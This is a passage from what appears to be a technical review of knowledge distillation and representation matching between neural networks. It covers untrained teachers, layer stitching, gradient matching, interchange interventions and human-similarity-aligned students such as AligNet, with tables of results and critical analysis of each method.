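| Student | Teacher | Task | No teacher | Trained teacher | Untrained teacher |
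|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 blocks | ResNet-18 | Photographs | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide blocks | ResNet-18 | Photographs | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-50 without shortcuts | ResNet-50 | Photographs | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | Copying numbers | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | Parity | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
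| Recurrent | Transformer | Next token (perplexity, lower is better) | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

No single explanation fits all six rows. For the convolutional student and the parity task, only a trained teacher helped, so learned content seems to matter there. The convolutional student already had most of its teacher's design, and lacked only the shortcuts that carry each block's input past it. For the wide student and the language task, an untrained teacher gave about 60% and a third of the benefit. For the deep fully connected student and the copying task, the untrained teacher was better than the trained one. (The paper's text also claims this for the wide student, but its figures show the trained teacher ahead.)

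Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that untrained teachers sometimes win because students can match them more easily. CKA usually rose faster with an untrained teacher, but this also happened on the language task, where the trained teacher was much better. Most of the untrained teacher's lead disappeared when they replaced the CKA loss with one based on a correlation between tables of distances. The deep student then scored 11.0% with a trained teacher and 11.7% with an untrained one. Even the best deep student was a very poor classifier compared with the trained ResNet-18, which scored 89%.

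They also compared the errors of two deep students, one guided by a ResNet-18 and the other by a vision transformer. They found that the error consistency between the students matched that between the teachers, and concluded that each student had adopted its teacher's prior. But two students can differ from each other as much as their teachers do without either resembling its own teacher.

A better test would be whether two students of separately initialised ResNets make more similar errors than a student of a ResNet and a student of a transformer. Comparing each student with its own teacher would not settle the question, because the student's accuracy is 7.5% and the teacher's is 89%. At those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.02, even if the teacher is right about every photograph that the student gets right.

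### A teacher that sees only noise

In another experiment, the deep student received photographs while its untrained ResNet-18 teacher received random noise. The student did worse than when both networks received the photographs, but it still avoided the overfitting that ruins this kind of network. Subramaniam and colleagues take this as strong evidence that guidance transfers a prior, because the teacher had no information about the images.

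The mathematics of CKA points to general regularisation instead. Each noise input is an independent draw from the same distribution, so over many batches the teacher's centered, normalised Gram matrix must on average treat every pair of inputs alike. The only centered matrices that do this are multiples of H, the centering matrix in the CKA formula. If L̄ is the student's centered Gram matrix, the average CKA over the possible noise batches is therefore

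average CKA = c · trace(L̄) / ‖L̄‖_F

where c is a positive number that depends on the teacher's layer. This is largest when all the photographs in the batch are equally far apart in the student's representation. On average, then, the loss simply encourages the student to keep different photographs distinct. The teacher's design affects only how strongly it does so at each layer.

Any other untrained network should give about the same benefit, and so might a penalty that rewards spread directly, without a teacher. The extra benefit from showing the teacher real photographs is better evidence for an architectural prior, but confirming this would require a comparison with an untrained fully connected teacher.

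### Removing the teacher after 150 steps

Subramaniam and colleagues also removed the teacher after 150 training steps. At 256 images per step, the student had by then trained on 38,400 images, about 3% of one pass through ImageNet. The student still didn't overfit during the rest of its training, and its training and validation losses stayed close together.

The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 develops this result. According to MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential*, a few steps of matching on random noise before the real task were enough to keep a deep fully connected network stable. The abstract of *Training the Untrainable* reports that using guidance only to initialise the network can reduce overfitting. In *GIM*, Duitama Cortes (2025) turned the idea into an initialisation method for fully connected image classifiers.

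For these networks, then, the benefit comes at least partly from a better starting point. It is less clear why that starting point is better. The reason could be something specific to convolutional networks, or just that the representations are better spread out.

### Converting one design into another

A follow-up, *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025), separates matching from task training completely. They replaced a teacher's layers one at a time with layers of a different kind. After each replacement, they trained all the new layers added so far to match the original teacher's representations, usually with CKA. They trained the new network on the task only after the conversion was complete, and without the teacher. The networks in the "no teacher" column trained on the task for as many steps as the others spent on matching and task training combined.

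The last column shows how much of the trained teacher's benefit an untrained teacher also gave. The first three rows give top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and the last two give perplexity.

| Conversion | No teacher | Untrained teacher | Trained teacher | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 40.0% | 60.9% | 62.1% | 94% |
| DINOv2 to a network that processes each patch separately | 68.7% | 70.4% | 72.6% | 43% |
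| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 71.6% | 73.8% | 55% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent | 119.4 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 89% |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 28.0 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 96% |

The first and fourth rows are the most striking because their gains are large and nearly all of the gain appears without a trained teacher. The last row is weak evidence because its gains are only about twice the standard error. With a second similarity loss, based on nearest neighbours, an untrained DINOv2 gave no benefit.

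The remaining gap between trained and untrained teachers may overstate how much matching transfers from teacher to student. In the published algorithm, the student starts as a copy of the teacher. The GPT-2 and DINOv2 conversions replace only the attention layers, so a trained teacher's other weights would be copied directly into the student.

The training procedure mattered much more than the teacher's knowledge. When the researchers froze each new layer before adding the next, the fully connected network reached only 30.7% with a trained ResNet-18 as its teacher, worse than with no teacher. Letting the earlier layers keep training raised this to 62.1%. The teacher was the same in both cases, so the 31-point difference must come from optimisation.

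*Network of Theseus* also tried the staged procedure with output distillation. Output distillation was competitive with CKA when the teacher was trained, but worse than using no teacher when the teacher was untrained. Using CKA to match a ResNet-18 to a badly chosen teacher, a fully connected network, did not reduce the ResNet's final performance. An untrained teacher was disastrous for the robot policies described earlier, but those policies already performed well at the start and had to keep matching the teacher while they learned the task.

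### When failing to copy is what helps

An untrained teacher's outputs can also be useful if the student doesn't have to use them as answers. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained students without labels to match the outputs of untrained networks with the same design as the students. They then froze each student and fitted a linear readout to the representation before its last few layers.

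On CIFAR-10, the readout classified 36.6% of images correctly with an untrained VGG11 teacher and 52.0% with its student. A linear classifier on the pixels got 39.0%. Students scored higher than their teachers with both network designs and on all four datasets. Features learned on TinyImageNet also worked on CIFAR-10.

An exact copy of the teacher would have scored 36.6%, so the student improved because it differed from the teacher. The best students started almost exactly at the teacher's weights, where the loss is nearly zero, but moved away and settled in a different minimum. Students that started from unrelated random weights also improved, though less.

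Training on noise instead of images gave no benefit, so the student's new features came from the images. Sarnthein and colleagues attribute these features to how gradient training behaves, and found that the students resembled networks after one or two passes of ordinary training. Similarly, *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2022) found that output distillation almost always made training more efficient, even with the worst teacher tested.

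This is consistent with the failure of output distillation in the conversion experiments. In those experiments, an untrained teacher supplied random targets for the same outputs that were also used to predict the class. Sarnthein and colleagues instead discarded the matched outputs and trained a new readout on labels.

### Matching the wrong layers

A different control keeps the trained teacher but scrambles the match. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 12-layer language models into three-layer students, or a model with 12 layers in each half into one with three in each half. All the students matched the teacher's outputs, and most also matched its hidden activations, using one of four pairings:

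- Forward pairing matches early student layers to early teacher layers and late ones to late ones.
- Reverse pairing matches early student layers to late teacher layers.
- All-to-one pairing matches every student layer to the teacher's middle layer.
- Random pairing shuffles the teacher layers used in forward pairing.

These are the results for students that started from random weights. The last two rows give BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text.

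| Task | Outputs only | Forward | Reverse | All-to-one | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 63.2% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 61.2% | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| Is a film review positive? | 81.1% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
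| English to Romanian | 8.0 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Structured data to text | 38.8 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 33.9 | 32.7 |

On the first five tasks, every pairing beat output distillation alone, and reverse pairing usually performed similarly to forward pairing. On the last task, every pairing hurt performance, and Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

Engineers usually start the student with layers copied from the teacher. With this start, the gains from matching representations were smaller, and the pairing mattered a little more. For film reviews, forward pairing added 3.6 points and reverse pairing added 0.9. For translation, forward pairing added 0.3 BLEU, and the other three pairings did worse than matching outputs alone.

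Yu and colleagues attribute the similar results to the teacher's layers pulling the student in similar directions. With squared error, a student representation s moves towards its target t along t − s. If s = (0, 0) and two teacher layers are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), the cosine of the angle between the two pulls is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so either target moves the student in much the same direction. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on two of the tasks, and most were acute.

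The experiment shows that a student can benefit without reproducing the order of its teacher's computations. What the teacher learned may still matter, because every pairing used a trained teacher's activations for the right sentence. Matching each sentence with the activations for a different one would preserve the activations' typical size and spread but remove the information about the sentence. If the student still improved, the cause would be regularisation. Using an untrained teacher would test whether any remaining benefit depended on what the teacher had learned.

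### Why a prior may be worth inheriting

Passing on an architectural prior is useful for steering training, because many functions fit the same training data and the prior affects which one the student learns, and so how it handles unfamiliar inputs. The teacher also doesn't need to behave well already. An engineer could choose an untrained network for a tendency built into its design, then use it to train a student whose own design takes less compute to run.

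An untrained teacher can't pass on anything that depends on training, such as the insensitivity to colour that Ojha and colleagues' teacher learned from recoloured photographs. To test directly whether an untrained convolutional teacher had passed its prior to a fully connected student, one could shift photographs by a few pixels and measure how often the student's output changes, then repeat the experiment with an untrained teacher that has no built-in tolerance to shifts.

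## Can a representation loss be tied to what the network does?

A student can match its teacher's representation and still have the wrong coordinates, lack a small but important feature, or behave differently on inputs outside the training set. Researchers have tried to close these gaps by including more of the network in the comparison, such as the teacher's readout or its response to small changes. These students are usually more accurate than those trained by output distillation. The studies mostly report accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher, so it is harder to tell whether the students are also more like their teachers.

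### Stitching two networks together

Stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used to compare classifiers, tests whether one network can work with another's representation. If h_A is the early part of network A, g_B is the later part of network B and S is a small linear layer between them, the stitched network is

f(x) = g_B(S(h_A(x)))

In distillation, A would be the student and B the teacher.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) compared two ways of finding S. Direct matching uses least squares to map A's activations onto B's and ignores the outputs. Task-loss matching freezes both networks and trains S so that the stitched network gives B's answers. With pairs of ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random initialization, task-loss matching preserved nearly all of B's accuracy at most layers and about 80% at the worst one. Direct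 matching worked at some layers, but accuracy collapsed at others.

They also tested whether a working stitch requires a high CKA. They stitched a trained network to itself, initialized S as the identity, and then trained S to lower the CKA between the original and stitched activations without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. Even without a penalty on CKA, it tended to fall as training on the task loss improved a stitched network.

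### When a good stitch misleads

A stitching layer trained on the task can also make very different representations look alike. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) used the accuracy of stitched networks to find the layer most similar to a given layer of the same network, which should always be the layer itself. They also looked for the corresponding layer in a second network of the same design. The table shows how often each score identified the right layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

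| Score | Same ResNet-18 | Same vision transformer | Another ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% |

To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unfamiliar ones. The detectors could often separate the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly. The stitching layer had found activations that the receiving layers don't normally receive but that still make them give the right answer.

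A failed stitch is therefore better evidence than a successful one, at least when S is trained on the task. Direct matching is a stricter test because S is trained without information about what the readout responds to. Balogh and Jelasity also removed directions from representations and checked how well each score tracked the resulting drop in a linear readout's accuracy. Direct matching tracked the drop better than CKA in all six combinations of dataset and network design, with rank correlations 0.01 to 0.26 higher.

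### The teacher's later layers as a loss

Liu, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation*, turned stitching into a training loss. They start from a small example in which a network's middle layer has two units, m₁ and m₂, and its output is

m₁⁴ + 5m₂²

If the teacher's activations are (4, 4), its output is 336. Students at (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same squared error, but the teacher's later layers would output 161 for the first and 301 for the second. In real networks, too, errors of the same size change the output more in some directions than in others. Liu and colleagues shifted a trained classifier's activations by a fixed distance, choosing among 512 random directions. Accuracy fell by 24 points when they always chose the direction that changed the output most, and by 11 points when they chose the one that changed it least.

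Their method feeds the student's projected activations into the teacher's later layers and penalises any difference from what those layers produce with the teacher's own activations:

L₁ = d(g_T(t), g_T(r(s)))

Here t and s are the teacher's and student's activations, r is a learned projection and d is a distance. The full loss adds up such differences at every later stage, ending with the output probabilities. A second loss works in the other direction, feeding the teacher's activations into the student's later layers and training those layers to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

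These stitched losses penalize the student for missing the small feature. In the earlier cat-or-dog example, L₁ would be large despite the nearly perfect CKA, because the teacher's readout would give the wrong answer half the time when applied to the student's representation.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three students of the same teacher, whose own accuracy was 79.4%.

| What the student matched, besides labels | ResNet8x4 | ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV2 |
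|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 74.8% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Outputs, with a hint loss | 75.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Outputs, with the stitched losses | 75.9% | 76.7% | 77.4% |
| Outputs, with both | 76.6% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

The full method scored 1.9 to 3.9 points higher than output distillation, but an ordinary hint loss produced more than half of that gain for two of the three students. Removing the ordinary output loss from the full method made almost no difference, presumably because the stitched losses already compare outputs.

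Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that a student could learn unnatural activations that happen to produce the right outputs when passed through the teacher's later layers. The hint loss should help prevent this by keeping the student's activations close to the teacher's. As a check, Liu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the teacher's activations and then fed them the student's. At the later of two layers, the ShuffleNetV2 student scored 77.0% with the full method and 73.8% with output distillation and hints, while the teacher scored 78.4%. The student had never trained against these classifiers, so it's unlikely to have learned to exploit their quirks.

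### Keeping the teacher's readout

A simpler remedy for mismatched coordinates is to give the student the teacher's readout. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation with the Reused Teacher Classifier*, copied the teacher's last layer into the student, froze it, and trained everything below it with one loss:

L = ‖t − P(s)‖²

P is a projector of three convolutional layers. Unlike the projection in a hint loss, it remains part of the student after training. The method needs no labels. If the loss reached zero on an input, the student and teacher would give the same output.

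On CIFAR-100, students trained this way were 1.4 to 3.7 points more accurate than output-distilled ones across the 14 main pairs of networks. In single runs on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student scored 71.7%, compared with 71.3% for output distillation and 70.6% with no teacher. Three of the CIFAR-100 students were slightly more accurate than their teachers, so they can't have been exact copies.

The method replaces output distillation rather than supplementing it. When Chen and colleagues trained the student's own readout with an output loss at the same time, results were clearly worse in all four pairs they tried, whichever readout they used for testing.

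They also froze the matched students and trained a new linear readout on labels.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | ResNet-110x2 | 77.8% | 77.6% |
| WRN-40-1 | WRN-40-2 | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-8x4 | ResNet-32x4 | 78.1% | 52.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-32x4 | 78.4% | 21.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a good readout is hard to learn, even from well-matched features. The absence of the projector may also explain the result. In their notation, the student's own readout comes directly after its encoder, before the projector. If the new readouts were placed there too, they lacked the projector's three layers as well as the teacher's last layer. Replacing the projector with a single layer lowered the ResNet-8x4 student's accuracy from 78.1% to 75.2%.

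Reusing the readout doesn't protect small features, because the loss still measures the size of the student's error, not its effect on the scores.

Reusing more of the teacher's layers raised the same student's accuracy to 78.5% and then 78.9%, close to the teacher's 79.4%. But each reused layer makes the student larger, and a student that reused all of them would be identical to the teacher. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Student Self-Knowledge Distillation Using Diffusion Model*, use the teacher's classifier only during training, to guide a small diffusion model that cleans up the student's features. The student then learns to match the cleaned features.

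### Weighting units by their effect on the output

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, estimate how much each teacher unit affects the output and match only the most influential ones. For a small change δ to the teacher's representation h,

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂hᵢ) · δᵢ

where f is a single number that summarises the output, the sum of the log-probabilities of all possible answers. Averaging the size of each derivative over the training inputs gives every unit a score:

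Gᵢ = average of |∂f/∂hᵢ|

The average change in f is then at most Σᵢ Gᵢ|δᵢ|, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of δ. Errors in units with a small Gᵢ therefore do little harm. If the teacher has 1,024 units and the student 768, the method keeps the 768 teacher units with the highest scores and pairs each with one student unit. The loss is

L = Σₘ (1 − Cₘ)²

where Cₘ is the correlation, over a batch, between the two units in pair m. No projection is needed.

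To test the scores, Saadi and Wang removed half the units from a GPT-2 model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the highest-scoring half lowered its accuracy from 68.2% to 54.5%, removing a random half lowered it to 66.4%, and removing the lowest-scoring half didn't lower it at all. On film reviews, however, removing the highest-scoring half lowered accuracy by only one point, so the remaining units must have carried much the same information.

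In distillation, the new method improved classification modestly. A small BERT student classified 89.6% of film reviews correctly after output distillation, 90.1% when it matched the teacher by CKA, and 90.6% with the new method in place of output distillation. In a news-summarisation test, the new loss was combined with an output loss, and the student scored 30.5 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 27.4 for output distillation and 29.2 for CKA. Removing any part of the combined loss made the summaries worse.

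The derivation supports the method less than it might seem to. It bounds the effect of small errors, but the correlation loss doesn't keep errors small, because it ignores each unit's scale. The scores also depend on the coordinates, so rotating the representation would change which units look important. With two classes and a linear readout directly after the matched layer, the derivative works out as

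∂f/∂hᵢ = (1 − 2p) · wᵢ

where p is the probability of the first class and wᵢ is the difference between unit i's two readout weights. The factor (1 − 2p) is the same for every unit, so the ranking depends only on the size of wᵢ. In that case, the method simply picks the units with the largest readout weights, including any whose activations hardly vary.

### Matching input gradients

The methods so far compare the networks only at the training inputs. Matching how the outputs change around each input should extend the match a little further, which matters most for adversarial attacks. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, added a gradient term to ordinary output distillation:

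L = L_labels + L_outputs + λ · ‖∇ₓℓ_S − ∇ₓℓ_T‖

Here ℓ_S and ℓ_T are the student's and teacher's label losses on image x, so their gradients show which pixel changes would increase each loss most.

Shao and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the student is at least as robust as its teacher around the training images. The first assumption is that the student's loss is zero on all of them. The second is that both networks are linear throughout the range of changes that the teacher can withstand. Then, for any change ε in that range,

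f_S(x + ε) = f_S(x) + ε · ∇f_S(x) = f_T(x) + ε · ∇f_T(x) = f_T(x + ε)

and the student gives the teacher's answer.

The proof has a gap, because it needs the gradient of every class score to match, while the loss compares only one weighted sum of them:

∇ₓℓ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∇ₓzₖ

Suppose the correct class has probability 0.5 and two wrong classes have 0.25 each. If, compared with the teacher, a change to the image raises the student's score for one wrong class and lowers its score for the other by the same amount, the sum stays the same. The student can therefore match the teacher's loss gradient and still switch to a wrong answer that the teacher would avoid. This can't happen with only two classes. The first assumption causes another problem. When the label loss is zero, p equals y, so every term in the sum is zero and matching the gradients constrains nothing.

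In practice, the gradient term helped a good deal, but the results fell far short of the guarantee. The table shows results for a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Student's training | Clean images | Attack of 4 | Attack of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Output distillation | 92.6% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
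| Output distillation with gradient matching | 93.0% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Output distillation on attacked images | 91.7% | 49.5% | 20.7% |
| Outputs and gradients on attacked images | 90.7% | 52.6% | 27.5% |
| (Robust teacher) | 84.9% | 72.3% | 56.7% |

Results on ImageNet suggest that much of this robustness isn't inherited. Under one attack, a ResNet-18 distilled from a robust ResNet-50 got 1.5% of images right with output distillation and 37.5% with gradient matching. With an ordinary vision transformer as the teacher, gradient matching still gave 32.7%. The transformer itself scored only 24.6%, so the student can't have inherited all of its robustness. The ResNet-50 scored 59.4%, but its student did only about five points better than the transformer's. The two teachers also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's robustness. The gradient term may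 work partly by keeping the student's own gradients small, which many teachers could help with.

On ImageNet, gradient matching also left the robust teacher's ResNet-18 student less accurate on clean images than output distillation did (54.2% compared with 66.3%). A vision transformer that had already been through large-scale training kept its accuracy on clean images, which was 77.6% before gradient matching and 77.7% after.

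### Swapping activations

Two networks can reach the same answers by different steps. Suppose a teacher adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, while its student computes b + c and then adds a. Both output 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 60 for (10, 20, 30). We can tell them apart by replacing each network's intermediate sum for (10, 20, 30) with the one it computed for (1, 2, 3). The teacher then outputs 3 + 30 = 33, and the student outputs 5 + 10 = 15.

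This procedure is called an interchange intervention. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) made it a training loss:

L = Σ CE(S[x₁ → x₂], T[x₁ → x₂])

S[x₁ → x₂] is the student's output for x₂ after activations from x₁ have replaced some of its own, and T[x₁ → x₂] is the teacher's output after the same swap in the corresponding layers. CE is the cross-entropy between these outputs, which is lowest when they are identical. At each training step, Wu and colleagues picked one student layer at random and swapped its activations at 30% of the tokens.

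The teacher was a twelve-layer BERT, and the students were six-layer versions. All the students, including the baseline, learned from the text itself and from the teacher's outputs and last hidden layer. The table shows averages over 15 runs. GLUE is the average score on a set of language tasks.

| Corresponding layers | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 15.7 | 75.8 |
| All student layers with teacher layers | 13.6 | 76.7 |
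| Middle layer with middle layer | 14.3 | 76.7 |
| Two early student layers with two late teacher layers | 14.9 | 76.8 |

Swapping helped even though the student already matched the teacher's outputs, but the reason may not be that corresponding layers learned to do the same job. The last row pairs early student layers with late teacher layers, which makes little sense for that purpose, yet it improved the GLUE score as much as the other pairings did. Perplexity was better with the fuller correspondence. Each swap also gives the student an additional teacher output to learn from, which could account for part of the gain. A direct test would compare the two networks' outputs on new sentences after swapping layers, including layers that were not paired in training.

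Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a student has learned better intermediate steps. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that three models distilled on DeepSeek-R1 data were more accurate than an instruction-tuned model but showed no improvement in the causal structure of their reasoning.

### What the teacher has to provide

The table shows what each method needs from the teacher besides hidden activations, which all of them except input-gradient matching use.

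| Method | Also needed from the teacher | Tested on top of output distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Stitched losses | Outputs, and later layers that can process the student's activations | Yes |
| Reused readout | The readout's weights | No, it replaces output distillation |
| Output-weighted units | Gradients of the output with respect to hidden units | In summarisation, but not in the main classification tests |
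| Input-gradient matching | Outputs, and gradients with respect to the input (but no activations) | Yes |
| Activation swapping | Outputs after someone has replaced part of its activity | Yes |

So gains often remain when the student already matches the teacher's outputs. In Han's experiment, however, a hint loss slightly worsened a language model. Tying the loss to function may not explain this difference, because a plain hint loss also improved Liu and colleagues' image students. Their students started from random weights, while Han's was already a trained language model.

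Researchers can collect a human teacher's answers and record some of their brain activity with a scanner. But they can't copy the person's readout into a network, calculate the gradient of the person's answer with respect to each pixel, or replace the activity in one brain area with the pattern from another image and ask what the person sees.

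## What happens when the teacher is a person or a brain?

Asking people about each of a million photographs is impractical, so the largest experiments with human teachers use a surrogate, a network that researchers fit to a limited set of human answers and then distil into other networks. The surrogate can predict answers for any image. As a control, researchers can distil the same network without fitting it to human answers. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, the human answers had a large effect on how student networks judged similarity, but only a small effect on how well they learned to classify from a single example. Most of the gain in that task came from the surrogate's earlier training.

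### Choosing the odd one out

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used people's answers from THINGS, a collection of images of everyday objects. The 12,340 participants looked at three images at a time and chose the one least like the other two. They gave 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, with one image per object. The answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

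A network can take the same test. It computes the similarity S of each pair of images in a triplet, and the image outside the most similar pair is its odd one out. For training, a softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

P(a and b go together) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

If the similarity is 3 between a cat and a dog, and 1 between either animal and a car, the network gives the cat and dog a probability of about 0.79 and each of the other two pairs about 0.11. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pair that the person kept together. Because this loss is relational, it contains no information about what a person would call the objects.

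People disagree about many triplets, which limits how well any network can predict their answers. On THINGS, guessing gets 33.3% right, and the best achievable score is about 66.7%.

### Equally human-like, but not equally useful

The 2023 study left its networks frozen and learned only a linear map of their features, x′ = Wx + b. Several of the networks were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The first map, which the study calls naive, used the human loss and a penalty on large weights. The second, called gLocal, also had to preserve each network's existing neighbourhoods:

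L = (1 − α) · L_human + α · L_local + λ · ‖W − mI‖²

L_local compares the similarities among ImageNet photographs before and after the map. The last term keeps W close to mI, where I is the identity matrix and m is the average of W's diagonal entries.

The table shows how often each network's odd one out matched the human choice and how accurate a linear classifier was after training on five examples per class.

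| Network | Measure | Original | Naive map | gLocal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Human choices matched | 52.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| | Accuracy from five examples | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP, large transformer | Human choices matched | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| | Accuracy from five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| The same design, other training data | Human choices matched | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
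| | Accuracy from five examples | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |

The naive and gLocal maps matched human similarity judgments almost equally well, but their classification accuracy differed by 14 to 22 points. The human judgments did not determine most of what mattered for the classifier. For the large transformer, the naive map preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12% of photographs, compared with 76% for gLocal. The two transformed representations had similar large principal components and differed mainly in the smaller ones, which barely affect CKA.

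The improvement over the original network also has a limited meaning. A linear readout with weights v and offset c gives the transformed features the score

v · (Wx + b) + c = (Wᵀv) · x + (v · b + c)

The right-hand side is a linear readout of the original features, so if W is invertible, the map adds nothing that a linear readout couldn't already compute. The map helps when labels are scarce because it changes which solutions a penalty on large readout weights favors.

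Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the map to deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was an object that people had not chosen. This either left the representation unchanged or made it substantially worse, so the content of the answers matters. Sensible similarity judgments from a non-human source would have been a stricter control than wrong answers. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the gLocal map didn't consistently help, possibly because their features lacked the concepts that people use.

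### How AligNet works

AligNet extends this idea from a linear map to the whole student. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with SigLIP, another network that learns from images and captions, and fitted a linear map of its features to the THINGS answers. This raised its score from 44.2%, about a third of the way from guessing to the human ceiling, to 61.7%, or 85% of the way.

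They trained the map on probabilities instead of single choices. They estimated these probabilities with a statistical model called VICE, because most triplets have too few answers to show how divided people are. VICE gives every object an average position and a variance in a space of concepts. They drew 50 sets of positions and averaged the resulting predictions to get a probability for each pair in a triplet. If people would probably split 60–30–10 on a triplet, the surrogate is trained to output those proportions.

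The map is a 1,152 × 1,152 matrix plus an offset. Rotating its output would leave every inner product unchanged, so the human answers determine only how much each direction in SigLIP's features counts towards similarity and where the zero point lies. All the surrogate's other information about an image comes from SigLIP.

Muttenthaler and colleagues next generated questions that no person had answered. They ran the surrogate on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and sorted its representations into 500 clusters. They then made ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the surrogate's three probabilities for each triplet. Students trained on random triplets did consistently worse at classification than students trained on these. Choosing triplets by ImageNet's labels worked as well as choosing them by cluster.

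Finally, they trained each student to reproduce the surrogate's probabilities:

L = KL(p_T ‖ p_S) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the three pairs, θ is the student's current weights, and θ₀ is its weights before this training. The second term discourages changes that would erase what the student learned earlier. The temperature is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student, presumably because the student's raw inner products are much larger.

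The main students were seven vision transformers. Three had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, two had learned from unlabeled images, one had learned to write captions, and one was a smaller SigLIP. The loss used their last representation before any readout. For classification tests, the researchers froze the student and trained a new linear readout on labels, so the student did not need the teacher's coordinates.

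### Do the students judge similarity as people do?

For a new test called Levels, 473 people chose the odd one out in triplets of ImageNet photographs. Some triplets showed three broadly different things, some showed three things from one category, and some showed two things from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the majority choice counted as the human answer.

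The supplement to Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same work gives results for every student, including those from the most important control, in which the students learned from SigLIP without the map fitted to human answers. The table averages these results over the seven students.

| Test | Before | Plain SigLIP as teacher | Human-fitted SigLIP as teacher | Human ceiling |
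|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Levels, broadly different things | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Levels, same category | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Levels, two from one category | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

The students' scores also became much more alike. When the things being compared were broadly different, scores ranged from 35% to 57% before AligNet and from 66% to 69% afterwards. In one transformer, lizards were originally close to some plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds, but after training they were closer to other animals.

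Two of the averages are above the human ceiling, but this doesn't mean the students match human judgments better than people do. The ceiling measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, while the network's score measures how often it agrees with the majority of all five. If people split 60–40 between two answers on every triplet, a network that always gives the popular answer agrees with the majority of five people about 68% of the time. With the same split, one person agrees with the majority of four others only about 53% of the time, if ties are broken at random.

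The researchers also compared the students' uncertainty with the time people took to answer. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of a student's three probabilities, which is highest when all the pairs look equally similar. For broadly different things, the correlation between entropy and response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. (The supplement's text puts the later figure closer to 0.4.) The training data contained no response times, but the soft labels reflected how much people disagree. In Levels, disagreement correlated with response time at 0.33 to 0.44, so this result is not fully independent of the training signal.

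### The same teacher without the people

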